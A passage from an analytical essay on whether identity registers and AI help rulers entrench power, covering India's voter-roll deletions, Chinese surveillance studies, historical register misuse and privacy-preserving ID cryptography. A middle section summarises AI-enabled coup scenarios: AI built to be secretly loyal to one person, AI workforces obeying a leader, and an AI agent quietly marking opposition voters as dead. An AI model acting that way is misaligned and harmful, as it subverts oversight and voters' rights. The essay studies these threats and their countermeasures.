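- a grandparent was less than 40 years older;
- more than six voters had named the same parent.

These are ordinary if-then rules, like many in Xinjiang's police platform, and they flag many honest people. For example, Mukherjee and Mukhopadhyay are two forms of the same Bengali surname, and a family may use both. Older couples in rural Bengal often had seven children. At a hearing in January 2026, one of the Supreme Court's judges questioned the 15-year rule because child marriage occurs in India. The Court told the Commission to display the flagged voters' names in public offices and let them submit documents through a representative.

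AI may have contributed at two other points. Mamata Banerjee, the state's chief minister at the time, alleged that the Commission had used AI tools to digitise the handwritten and printed rolls of 2002, and that errors by these tools had produced false mismatches. Press reports in late 2025 described a plan to use AI to find the same face under different names. It is not known how many people lost their vote because of either, and there appears to be no public audit of the rules. The example suggests that crude software can put millions of people's votes in question, and that more capable AI might have flagged fewer of them because it could recognise two spellings of one surname.

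Officials can flag 12.5 million people with one query, but someone has to hear each appeal individually. Hindustan Times' *Deletion from electoral roll doesn’t take away citizenship* (2026) reports that more than 3 million appeals from voters facing exclusion were still pending in July 2026, after the state had elected a new assembly. Voters who eventually win these appeals will still have missed that election. The backlog averages over 10,000 appeals for each of the assembly's 294 seats, and 100 officials each deciding 50 cases a day would need about 600 working days to clear it.

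### The Election Commission's defence and the Supreme Court

The Commission defended the revision by pointing out that India's constitution reserves the vote for adult citizens and puts the Commission in charge of the rolls, and that the law allows a special revision at any time. It said migration, unreported deaths and double registrations had made the old lists unreliable. It promised that officials would not strike anyone off the draft roll without notice and a hearing, and noted that political parties had tens of thousands of local agents who could object to mistakes but seldom did. It also said that losing a place on the roll would not end anyone's citizenship.

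On 27 May 2026 the Supreme Court largely agreed and upheld the Bihar revision. It settled one dispute by reading a provision that allows a special revision for "any constituency" to cover all 243 of the state's constituencies at once. It also held that judges should not interfere with the Commission's policy choices, relying on its earlier decision about the government's sudden withdrawal of most banknotes in 2016. Anand objects that judges should scrutinise a measure that takes away votes more closely than one about money. This seems right, particularly because people who lose their votes cannot use the next election to complain. Dasgupta (2026), in *Bihar to Bengal, the great Indian disenfranchisement*, argues more broadly that the exclusions undermine the principle that a government's legitimacy comes from the people.

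Judges have since tried to limit the consequences. In July the Court remarked that deletion from the roll does not take away citizenship, and agreed to consider the petition about West Bengal's backlog. On 25 August it added that deletion does not by itself remove a person's other rights, according to Jain's *Bihar SIR Judgment Clarifies That Electoral Roll Exclusion Won't Result In Loss* (2026). That hearing apparently concerned West Bengal residents who feared for their rations and domicile certificates. In October Ujjal Bhuyan, one of the Court's judges, called mass disenfranchisement "intrinsically arbitrary" and said the constitution does not allow two classes of citizens, one with votes and one without (Hindustan Times' *‘No amount of whataboutery can justify mass disenfranchisement’* (2026)), though his remarks did not alter the May judgment.

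The August statement was also only an oral remark. Hundreds of millions of voters have given the Commission their Aadhaar numbers, and ration offices hold the same numbers. A state government that obtained both lists could therefore identify deleted voters who still receive subsidised grain.

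## Whether identity systems and AI make rulers harder to remove

A government can ruin someone's life through their records without becoming harder to remove. Telangana wrongly took ration cards from some poor families, and in December 2023 the state's voters voted out the party responsible. Such harm entrenches a ruler only if it falls on people who could remove the ruler, or frightens them enough that they stop trying.

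### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that identity systems and AI lead to entrenchment has five premises:

1. Rulers lose power when voters reject them, crowds protest, powerful insiders turn on them or officials refuse orders.
2. These routes work because the ruler doesn't know in time who is involved, or can't do without them.
3. Linked identity records and AI supply much of the missing knowledge and make people easier to do without.
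4. Opponents can't fully make up for this by hiding, adapting or using AI themselves.
5. Rulers will gain control of such a system and use it this way before anyone can stop them.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Premise 5 depends mostly on a country's laws and politics. The table shows what premises 2 to 4 would mean for each way a ruler can lose power.

| Route | What linked records could add | What AI could add | What could still remove the ruler |
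|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Deleting opponents from the roll, or cutting off their benefits | Guessing how each person votes | A secret ballot and an honest count |
| Protest | Names, addresses and relatives of people in a crowd | Recognising faces and finding organisers in messages | A crowd too large to arrest |
| Elite defection | Insiders' family, property and travel records | Searching calls and messages for signs of a plot | A general whose troops are loyal to him |
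| Refusal by officials | A hold over their pay and families | Doing part of their work | Soldiers and guards whom machines cannot replace |

Venezuela shows how a government can target opposing voters without AI. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had signed petitions for a recall vote to remove him from office, and distributed the list throughout the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. Research cited in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) found that the earnings of people on the list fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. A secret ballot does not protect people who sign such petitions, because their signatures identify them.

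In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them and popular uprisings removed 32. This weakens the case against identity registers in particular, because a dictator already knows who the generals are and would gain much more from reading their messages than from having a list of 200 million citizens.

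How much surveillance prolongs a dictator's rule depends on which threat it reduces. Suppose a dictator has a 10 percent chance of losing power each year: 7 percentage points from insiders, 2 from protest and 1 from everything else, roughly in line with Svolik's count. His expected time in office is 1 ÷ 0.10, or ten years. If surveillance cut the risk from protest by a quarter, he could expect about 10.5 years. If it halved the risk from insiders, he could expect more than 15. This calculation treats the risks as separate, although generals often abandon a ruler because of mass protests.

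### A ruler who no longer needs staff

Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society because any of these groups can withhold its help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could replace these people with systems loyal to one person.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A leader could openly order a workforce of AI systems to put his commands first. Someone could also build AI that is secretly loyal to them and might pass that loyalty on to later systems it helps design. Or a few officials or executives could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or hack into military robots.

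In one scenario, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the government to follow presidential directives, with only minimal checks that the orders are legal. Some officials resign and the press objects, but judges under pressure let the plan proceed. After a coup, AI workers could make strikes ineffective. The new ruler could even replace the allies who had helped, which would prevent them from removing the ruler, as allies have done to most dictators.

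All this requires AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development and strategic planning, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years. AI can do much more office work now than it could then, but a ruler still needs armed people to clear protesters from a square. Replacing soldiers would also be dangerous for the ruler, since it would give them a reason to turn on him while they still can. Davidson and colleagues reply that military competition between countries could push governments to automate quickly anyway. They also think that countermeasures, such as audits for secret loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers, could make the risk very low if work on them starts early.

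Their report is not mainly about identity registers, and a coup could succeed without one. A register would probably matter more just after the coup. If railway workers went on strike, the new government could match the payroll to the register, find the strikers' homes and relatives, and stop their benefits. Officials in Pakistan already have most of these powers separately. Using them on 100,000 people at once would take many willing clerks, but AI agents could do the clerical work.

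Secret loyalties also pose a problem specific to registers, because false entries can look like the ordinary mistakes officials make in any large revision. If AI agents maintained an electoral roll, for example, one of them could quietly mark a few thousand opposition voters as dead or moved, and an auditor would have to examine the pattern of deletions to notice.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

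Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process in which nobody has to plan a coup. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, fill the army and the civil service, and mostly obey the law without being forced to. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even in dictatorships such as those that once ruled South Korea and Taiwan, this investment helped lead to democracy two generations later.

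If AI did most of the work, it would also produce most of the tax revenue. The state would then have less reason to educate people or keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on oil or other outside income and can therefore focus more on the army and the elite than on ordinary taxpayers. AI could also weaken the security forces' check on the government. A government cannot antagonise its police and soldiers too much, or the families and communities they come from, but it would not face this limit if machines did their jobs.

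Elections might continue, and politicians could still make the formal decisions while relying on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws. People might enjoy lower crime and better services while their protests and votes changed less and less. In the worst case, the state would serve no human interest at all. This differs from entrenchment as defined here because the politicians would have lost control too.

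Norway complicates the comparison with oil states. It earns enormous sums from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Outside income may do most damage where such institutions are weak. *Gradual Disempowerment* also relies on a history of how states came to extend rights, and researchers can't easily test how much of that expansion came from the state's needs and how much from popular movements. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That progress might falter if the institutions supporting it decayed too.

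Identity registers are not central to this argument either, but they could change how a state treats people whose work it no longer needs. If most people depended on government payments, an identity system would be the obvious way to deliver the money. Officials have trouble excluding one critic from cash or subsidised bread given to everyone, but if a payment is tied to a unique identifier, they can stop it for that person alone. The same system could also make payments automatic and hard for a local official to steal, as Andhra Pradesh's smartcards did. Much would therefore depend on who could stop a payment and how quickly a person could appeal.

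### Face recognition and unrest in China

Some of the best evidence on AI and political control comes from China in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local police bought face recognition after unrest, and whether it worked. They matched 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and makers of face-recognition AI.

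Police bought more in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area that usually contains several counties) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate was higher, at 0.35 to 0.38, when the researchers looked only at unrest that they could predict from local weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. But this method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24.

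Measuring the effect on later unrest was harder. Because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, a simple comparison could make it look as if face recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect in places that already had more of the technology. In their main model, with every quantity in standard deviations from its average, the effect of such weather on unrest was

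0.918 − 0.227 × (police stock of AI).

With an average stock, a one-unit rise in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.918 units. With a stock one standard deviation above average, the same rise raised unrest by 0.691 units, about a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone had no clear effect. Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers over the following year, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks.

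AI bought by banks, schools and hospitals did not have the same effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run or technologically advanced local governments. But police did not receive the technology at random, and places that bought a lot of it may have tightened control in other ways too. The reduction of a quarter is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in only two of the four models.

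Only about a quarter of the events counted as unrest in this study were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as calls for a change of policy or threats of a boycott. A weaker effect of bad weather on unrest in one prefecture also does not show that AI can keep a national government in power. Beraja and colleagues say that China's stability does not come mainly from AI, "(yet)".

They also found that within two years of a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49 percent more software than expected, including products for ordinary businesses, and had become about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys tools of control may therefore help companies improve them, so the effect could grow.

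The study does not isolate the role of identity records, but one contract suggests that they played a part. In 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang, a north-eastern province, ordered a face-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Heilongjiang had about 32 million residents at the 2020 census. Police could hardly have collected that many faces from criminal files, so the system presumably relied on identity photographs.

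### The Golden Shield and political arrests

Xu's study of China deals more directly with registers. The Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998, began by building local population databases. These held each resident's photograph, identity number, address and household, and were connected nationwide. A second database listed people whom the police wanted to watch. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports scanned identity cards. If someone on the list bought a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop them.

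In Xu's theory, a dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from people with mild complaints has to keep everyone fairly content, for instance through welfare. If surveillance reveals the committed opponents, the theory predicts more targeted repression and less public spending, because the dictator can arrest those opponents and has less need to keep everyone else content.

Xu tested this by comparing changes in repression between counties that received the new systems early and counties that received them later. This method accounts for permanent differences between counties, but it assumes that repression would have followed the same trend in both groups without the systems.

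| Phase of the project | What Xu compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Population databases and identity tracking, completed in 2005 | About 40 prefectures that finished on time with about 280 that did not | Local public security spending 3.6 to 11.6 percent higher |
| Street cameras, introduced from 2008 to 2012 | About 660 pilot counties with the rest | About 0.1 more political arrests per county each year, against an average of 0.13 |

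The increase in arrests is proportionally large, but it amounts to only about 63 extra recorded arrests a year across 660 counties. That could still matter if the people arrested would have organised everyone else. The gap between the two groups had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that by then the police might have arrested most of the dissidents, or people might have learned to hide.

Welfare and agricultural spending also grew more slowly in places that finished the population databases early. The later results on public services are less convincing. Pilot counties had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds and produced 4.7 percent less grain than expected, but had no fewer pupils in primary or middle schools. Xu counts grain because local governments support farming, but street cameras seem unlikely to have reduced harvests. Pilot counties may instead have been urbanising faster.

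Only the spending result concerns the register itself, because the finding on arrests comes from the camera phase, when every county may already have had a population database. The ministry had also praised the 40 early prefectures for their work, so their police forces may have been unusually ambitious. The spending data cover only two years after the databases were finished. The study gives reasonable grounds to conclude that digital surveillance helped Chinese police find some opponents, but much less evidence of how many of those arrests depended on a shared identity number.

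Both Chinese studies also describe older technology. Xu's data end in 2017 and Beraja and colleagues' data end in 2020, before language models could read messages or agents could prepare a case file. Newer systems might be considerably more effective, though neither study can show by how much.

### Reasons to expect less control

Later work has mostly questioned how widely such findings apply. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that every system for predicting dissent forces a ruler to choose between two mistakes. A low threshold catches innocent people and angers them, while a high one misses real opponents. Citizens adapt by changing what they say and which routes they take, and local officials alter figures to please their superiors, so the software learns from bad data.

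During the Covid pandemic, an app in China gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, which determined whether they could travel or enter a public place. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest over a banking scandal. This is one of the purest cases of political control through an identity record, but it did not work for long. Depositors gathered in the provincial capital that July, and the authorities soon began repaying some of them. In November, protests against Covid restrictions broke out in several cities. The government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks, but it also tracked down some of the protesters.

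A government can reduce false alarms by running further independent checks on everyone it has flagged. Anastasopoulos and Lian assume a single test in their arithmetic, so they overstate their case when they say that no amount of computing can overcome the false alarms. They also accept that AI is good at recognising people whom the state already suspects. That may be enough for many rulers, because the people most able to organise a protest or a coup are often well known.

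Protest has continued in China. Freedom House (2024) recorded 655 cases of dissent in the first three months of 2024, 21 percent more than a year earlier. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counted 846 from April to June 2026, 45 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, but attributes much of the fall to heavier censorship, which hides protests from researchers. Homeowners and workers led 60 percent of the cases it counted. A government can tolerate many disputes over unpaid wages and unfinished flats as long as they don't join into a national movement, so a high count of protests does not mean its rule is insecure.

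Surveillance can also provoke resistance. Hager and Krakowski (2022) used secret police records from Communist Poland in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* and found that places with more officers had more protests, though less sabotage. They published a correction of three errors in 2024. *State surveillance and collective dissent*, by Nandong, presents a mathematical model in which surveillance can create a climate of fear but can also give citizens an opportunity to coordinate. Poles often knew or suspected who was watching them, but people may react less strongly to a database search they never notice.

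Iran and Bangladesh suggest that a ruler's survival is often decided after crowds are already in the streets. Iran had installed AI cameras to find women who broke its dress code, but these did not prevent the uprising of January 2026, in which millions of people protested. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Bangladesh had a biometric identity register and fingerprint checks for SIM cards when protests drove out its prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, in August 2024. Security forces had killed hundreds of people, but the army would not keep shooting. Neither country's identity system decided the outcome, which supports Forethought's emphasis on soldiers and gives a reason to worry more about machines that can't refuse an order than about better identity records.

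### Registers that changed hands

Critics of universal registers often point to cases in which records passed to a much worse government. The best known case is the Netherlands. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept a card on every resident that recorded their religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, Jacob Lentz, who headed the national inspectorate of these registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register, and nearly all did. About 75 percent of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews were killed, compared with about 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France.

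Historians disagree about how much difference the register made. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, who studied the misuse of population data, argued that it contributed to the high death toll. Members of the Dutch resistance evidently thought it mattered, since they set fire to Amsterdam's register in March 1943, eight months after the mass deportations began. But Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes found that survival rates varied widely between Dutch municipalities even though all of them kept the same kind of records, so the zeal of local police and the chances of finding a hiding place must have mattered too. Belgium also had population registers, but they did not record religion, and the German authorities there were organised differently. In Denmark, which also had local registers, neighbours and officials helped almost all the Jews escape to Sweden. The register probably made the killing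 in the Netherlands more efficient, but nobody can say confidently how many people would have lived without it.

In Rwanda, the Belgian colonial administration introduced identity cards in the 1930s that labelled each holder as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa, and governments kept the label after independence. During the genocide of 1994, militias at roadblocks asked for the cards and killed people marked as Tutsi. They did not need a central register, because the card itself showed the holder's ethnicity. In villages the killers often did not need cards either, because they knew their neighbours. The cards mattered most at roadblocks, where strangers might otherwise have got through.

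In Afghanistan, the United States and its allies helped build biometric databases of soldiers, police, voters and others. One payroll system held about half a million records, some with the names of relatives. The Taliban took over many of these systems in August 2021, along with some American devices for scanning fingerprints and irises. Human Rights Watch later reported that a former commander said the Taliban had scanned his fingerprints and eyes while they held him. It also documented killings of former members of the security forces. But the Taliban also had employment files, informers and local knowledge, and little public evidence shows how many victims they found through biometrics.

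These cases strongly support the fear that a register can outlast the government that promised to use it carefully. They are weaker evidence that registers help rulers stay in power. The German occupation ended in military defeat, and the government behind the Rwandan genocide lost the war within about 100 days. Afghanistan's previous government had extensive records of its soldiers, but it fell within days when the soldiers stopped fighting.

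### Democracies with registers and dictatorships without them

A universal identity register is not sufficient to entrench a government, even over half a century. Norway introduced its national identity number in 1964 and Denmark in 1968, about two decades after Sweden, and all three countries use these numbers for tax, health care and welfare. Estonia has been one of the world's most digital states since the early 2000s. Voters in all four countries have repeatedly replaced their governments.

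Rulers can stay in power for decades without a national identity system. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party held the presidency for 71 years, until 2000, without a universal national identity card. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire for more than three decades, although his government had only a vague idea of how many people lived there.

Defenders of the entrenchment argument can reply that the Nordic countries are not a representative sample. People there may accept registers because they already trust the state, and independent courts and free newspapers would restrain a government with or without a register. Their record is therefore weak evidence of what the same register would do in Pakistan. Most of it also dates from before AI could search and interpret the registers' contents with little effort. This reply is fair, but it limits the claim to registers and AI in countries with weak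 checks on government, and the weak checks might account for most of the danger.

The evidence that technology helps rulers stay in power has an equally serious selection problem. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright report in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* that dictatorships that survived after 2000 used more digital repression on average than those that fell. Technology might have helped them survive, but a secure, wealthy dictatorship can also afford more cameras and has longer to install them. Russia and China already had powerful security services and weak courts before they bought face recognition. Barez and colleagues note that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic by one measure, but avoid claiming that machine learning was a central cause.

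### What could separate cause from selection

Comparing countries will take years to show whether these systems make rulers harder to remove. Suppose that dictators normally have a 10 percent chance of losing power each year, and that a linked identity system with AI lowers it to 7.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 2,000 country-years with such a system and another 2,000 without. With 90 dictatorships split evenly between the two groups, collecting these data would take about 44 years. If the system instead halved the risk to 5 percent, ten years would be enough. A moderate effect could therefore be important for decades before researchers could detect it this way.

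Researchers could learn more by comparing districts within a country. Governments often introduce identity systems district by district, and sometimes choose the order by lottery, as Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand did. Researchers could compare voter turnout, support for the ruling party, protests and political arrests in districts that got the system early and late. They would have to separate support given out of fear from support given out of gratitude, since a government that pays wages on time may win votes honestly. Delays caused by a failed contract or an equipment shortage could substitute for a lottery if they were unrelated to local politics.

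Ideally, researchers would also separate the effect of the identity number from that of AI by comparing four kinds of district: those with only a shared number, only AI tools, both, or neither. If arrests of organisers rose only where police had both, the combination would be the likely cause. If they rose just as much where police had AI but no shared number, the register would matter less than its critics think.

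The most direct evidence would come from logs of officials' searches of the identity register. If officials looked up opposition candidates, journalists or judges far more often in the months before an election, an auditor could see this well before any change in how often governments lose power. The auditor could also use the logs to check whether arrests followed the searches and whether officials who refused to run them lost their jobs. Operators such as UIDAI and NADRA already record many of the checks that pass through their systems, but governments inclined to misuse a register are the least likely to let an outsider read its logs.

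## Technical designs that limit what the operator can see and do

Logs of officials' searches help only while someone outside the government can read them. Some engineers want protection that lasts longer, so they design identity systems in which the operator never receives certain information.

The hard test for these designs comes when an operator that has behaved well for ten years falls under the control of people who want to stay in power. Those people inherit the operator's servers, keys and staff, and can change its rules. The test is whether they can then see each use of an identity, link one person's records, search for someone by face, or refuse someone service.

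### Aadhaar's virtual IDs, tokens and locks

In January 2018, days after a reporter for *The Tribune* bought access to Aadhaar records, UIDAI's *Enhancing Privacy of Aadhaar holders* (2018) introduced the virtual ID to make different organisations' lists harder to join. People can give this random 16-digit number instead of their Aadhaar number, and UIDAI's server looks up the real one. Each person has only one virtual ID at a time and can replace it, so an agency can't rely on it to recognise them later.

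Agencies still need to notice when one person opens two accounts, so UIDAI also gives them a 72-character token for each customer. The token stays the same whenever that customer returns to the same agency, but every other agency gets a different one. Two companies therefore cannot match their customers by comparing tokens.

The scheme lets "global" agencies, whose governing laws require them to use the Aadhaar number, continue to store it. NDTV reports that these are mostly government bodies. Daily Excelsior's *Treat virtual ID, UID token as Aadhaar number* reports that banks are also global agencies, while telephone companies are "local" ones that must use tokens. The exemption therefore covers many of the records that a hostile government would most want to link.

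UIDAI was also slow to enforce the change. Four weeks after the original deadline of 1 June 2018, it called the virtual ID "a critical security measure" in a circular, *Implementation of Virtual ID and UID Token and Limited e-KYC* (2018). But it kept granting extensions, and a 2019 circular with the same title gave most agencies until 31 July 2019 because some banks were still not ready.

People can also lock their biometrics through UIDAI's website or app. UIDAI's server then rejects every fingerprint, iris and face check on their number until they unlock them. This is useful against a thief with a copied fingerprint.

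These measures are reasonable protection against leaks and prying companies, but none of them restrains UIDAI itself. UIDAI creates the tokens and knows which Aadhaar number belongs to each virtual ID, so it can trace either back to a named person. The lock is an entry in UIDAI's own database, and a hostile operator could ignore it or switch it on against the holder's wishes. UIDAI also still has everyone's photograph and can cancel any number.

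### Austria's sector-specific identifiers

Austria gives each person a different number in each sector of government, such as tax or health. eid-privacy's *Overview of Privacy and Unlinkability* (2025), from a Swiss project that is designing a more private digital identity, describes these numbers as pseudonyms tied to one person and one group of services. In the original design, Austria derives them like this:

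1. Everyone in the central residence register has a 12-digit number, *r*.
2. An authority encrypts it with a secret key, *K*, to get the person's source number: *s* = E*ₖ*(*r*).
3. For each sector, software joins *s* to a short sector code and applies a hash function, H. The person's tax number is H(*s* + tax code), and their health number is H(*s* + health code).

A hash function is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse, so the tax office can't work back from its number to *s*, and without *s* it can't calculate the health number. If the tax office has a legal reason to ask a health agency about someone, it can obtain that person's health number, encrypted so that only the health agency can read it.

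Without the secret key, an agency could hash every possible 12-digit number until it found a match. There are a trillion such numbers, and a good graphics card can calculate more than ten billion of these hashes a second, so the search would take less than two minutes.

The key is also the weak point, because someone who had both *K* and the residence register could recalculate every sector's number for all 9 million residents in seconds and join all the files. Austria's independent data protection authority originally held the key, but it passed to a government ministry at the end of 2018. There is no sign that the ministry has misused it, but a hostile government would no longer need to take over an independent authority to get it.

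Giving a person a different ID number in each sector offers little protection if every agency also stores the same name and birth date. In a country of 9 million, those two details usually identify one person, and AI makes matching on them more reliable. Sector-specific numbers still prevent casual linking of records, and officials have to act deliberately to link them on a large scale.

### Estonia's X-Road

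Estonia took the opposite approach. It keeps its databases apart but uses the same 11-digit personal code in all of them. When a police officer wants a record from the health system, the exchange works roughly as follows:

1. The police's X-Road server signs the request and encrypts it.
2. It sends the request straight to the health system's server, not through a central database.
3. The health system's server checks that the police have permission to use that service, then signs and returns the answer.
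4. Both servers log the exchange, with a timestamp from an outside service.

A corrupt official who wanted to hide a search afterwards would have to alter the logs at both ends and defeat the timestamps. Citizens can also see many of these searches through an online tool, but it covers only the databases that have adopted it.

This protects well against a snooping officer but less well against a hostile government, which commands the agencies at both ends. Such a government could let the police query every database, and the shared code would make the results easy to join. The logs would provide strong evidence of this but wouldn't prevent it, and citizens could use that evidence only while they still had courts, newspapers or elections.

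*The Digital Identity Event Horizon*, a fierce critique by Diehm and Royer (2025), argues that accountability has failed as a safeguard. Its main example is DOGE's access to American records, which fits the point about logs, but the United States has a very different system.

Diehm and Royer also describe a flaw in Estonia's identity cards that went unnoticed for three years from October 2014 and affected more than 750,000 active cards. An attacker with enough computing power could have calculated a card's secret key from its public one. In November 2017 the government suspended the affected cards' certificates, so people couldn't use the cards online until they had updated them. The suspension was a sensible response to a real danger, but it also showed that the state could switch off the digital identities of more than half the country in one evening.

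Estonia's separate databases do not prevent face search either, because the state still keeps photographs from identity documents. In July 2021 a hacker downloaded nearly 300,000 of them.

### Signed credentials and the European wallet

A shop or office can check a credential in a digital wallet without contacting the operator, by using the state's public key to verify its signature. The wallets planned for the European Union also let people reveal one detail at a time. Before signing, the state combines each detail with a random number, called a salt, and hashes the result. It signs only the list of hashes. To prove her age, a woman reveals her birth date and its salt. The shop hashes them and finds the result on the signed list, but learns nothing about her address.

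This hides the address, but her uses of the credential can still be linked. The state's signature on her credential is unique, and so is the public key that ties the credential to her phone. Two shops that see the same signature know they served the same person. If a shop gives the signature to the state, officials can look it up in their issuance records and find her name. They can do this even years later if both the shop and the state kept their records.

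Credentials are currently issued in batches, with a new signature and key for each use, so that shops can't recognise a holder by a repeated signature. But the state creates every signature and can keep a list of them next to the holder's name. *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) points out that a malicious issuer could still link the single-use signatures.

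Batches also create a lot of work for the state, which would have to issue about 1.8 billion credentials a year if five million people each used one a day. Each wallet has to return for more, so the state can tell roughly how often its owner uses it and has regular opportunities to refuse new credentials.

The EU's regulation sets a much higher standard, requiring that the technical framework not let issuers "or any other party" obtain data that allows them to track or link what people do. In a separate talk, the cryptographer Anja Lehmann said that the present design does not meet this requirement. She listed unlinkability between issuer and verifier as "impossible" with ordinary signatures and batches. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups also warn that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

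Few Europeans can use an EUDI Wallet yet. A software vendor's tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), counted three wallets in production on 26 October, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots, across 37 jurisdictions. In December the European Commission was still working on the rules for certifying wallets, according to Daily Baltic. So there is still time to change the cryptography before hundreds of millions of people depend on it.

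### The Swiss votes and the delayed e-ID

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has had the most public argument about such a design. In 2021, 64 percent of voters rejected a law that would have let private companies run the system (Loh and Aad, 2026, *Switzerland's Trek Toward a National Digital Identity System*). Parliament passed a new law in 2024 under which the state would run it. In September 2025, 50.4 percent of voters approved that law, and in April 2026 the Supreme Court rejected an appeal to overturn the result, according to Biometric Update's *Switzerland delays digital ID rollout to strengthen trust infrastructure*.

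The public pressure changed the design. In December 2024 the government decided to delay protection against linking until a second phase, after the launch. Six months later it promised to issue credentials in batches from the first day, according to the Federal Office of Justice's *How to make the e-ID unlinkable* (2025). After the narrow vote, officials planned more changes. The Federal Office of Justice (2026) announced that the state's wallet app, swiyu, will automatically block requests for a person's social insurance number unless the law entitles the requester to it. That number is the closest thing Switzerland has to a unique identifier for joining records.

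The system's public registers contain keys and cancelled credentials but no personal data, so the registers alone can't be used to link people's uses and build profiles. The Federal Office of Justice's *Technology* page overstates this protection by concluding that such linking and profiling are impossible. In October 2025, the eid-privacy project listed seven possible abuses of the system and found no existing protection against two of them. In one, the government compares its issuing records with a verifier's. In the other, a verifier keeps a credential's serial number and later checks whether the state has cancelled it.

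The first gap may be partly deliberate. A person could secretly sell the use of their credential, for example to teenagers who want to pass an age check. According to eid-privacy, the proposed answer is to identify the seller by comparing the issuer's and the verifier's records, which is the abuse that privacy advocates want to prevent.

Officials had planned to launch the e-ID in the third quarter of 2026 at the earliest, but in June they postponed it because of advances in AI. Applicants prove who they are by filming their faces, and fedpol, the federal police office, compares an image from the video with photographs in official registers. Someone with a convincing deepfake could therefore obtain an e-ID in another person's name. The Federal Office of Justice's *New Timeline for the Introduction of the e-ID and the Trust Infrastructure* (2026) says that better detection will take time and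 gives no new launch date. The surrounding infrastructure should open in the first half of 2027 and could carry other documents, such as driving licences, before the e-ID. In October, Inside IT's *E-ID to Go* (2026) reported a proposal to start with a slimmed-down version of the e-ID.

Switzerland needs stored photographs to decide who gets a credential, and a later government could search them by face no matter how private the wallet is.

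### Anonymous credentials

For about 25 years, cryptographers have had a better defense against tracing, called an anonymous credential. It lets someone prove that the state signed a statement about them without showing the signature. The credential relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces another party that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose a wallet knows a secret number *x*, and everyone knows *y* = *g*^*x*, where all results are remainders after division by a prime number, *p*. With large enough numbers, nobody can feasibly work back from *y* to *x*. To prove that it knows *x*, the wallet takes part in a short exchange:

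1. The wallet picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *g*^*r*.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, *c*.
3. The wallet sends *s* = *r* + *cx*.
4. The verifier checks that *g*^*s* = *t* × *y*^*c*.

If *p* = 23, *g* = 2 and *x* = 7, then *y* = 13. If *r* = 5, then *t* = 9. With a challenge of 3, *s* is 26, which reduces to 4 because powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps. Both sides of the check come to 16. The verifier sees the 4 but can't extract the 7, because the random 5 masks it. A wallet that didn't know *x* could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. Real systems use numbers of about 77 digits.

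An anonymous credential applies the same idea to several secrets at once:

- **Issue.** The state checks who someone is and signs their details, together with a key locked inside their phone.
- **Show.** The wallet disguises the signature with fresh random numbers. It then proves that a valid state signature lies underneath, that the signed birth date is more than 18 years ago, and that this phone holds the key.
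- **Verify.** The shop checks the proof with the state's public key and doesn't contact the state.
- **Revoke.** The state publishes a list of cancelled credentials, and the wallet proves that its own hidden serial number is not on it.

If the shop later gives the state everything it received, nothing in the proof will match the state's issuing records. The proof can also show only that a figure falls within a range, as when someone proves that they earn more than 50,000 without revealing their salary (Gasser, 2024).

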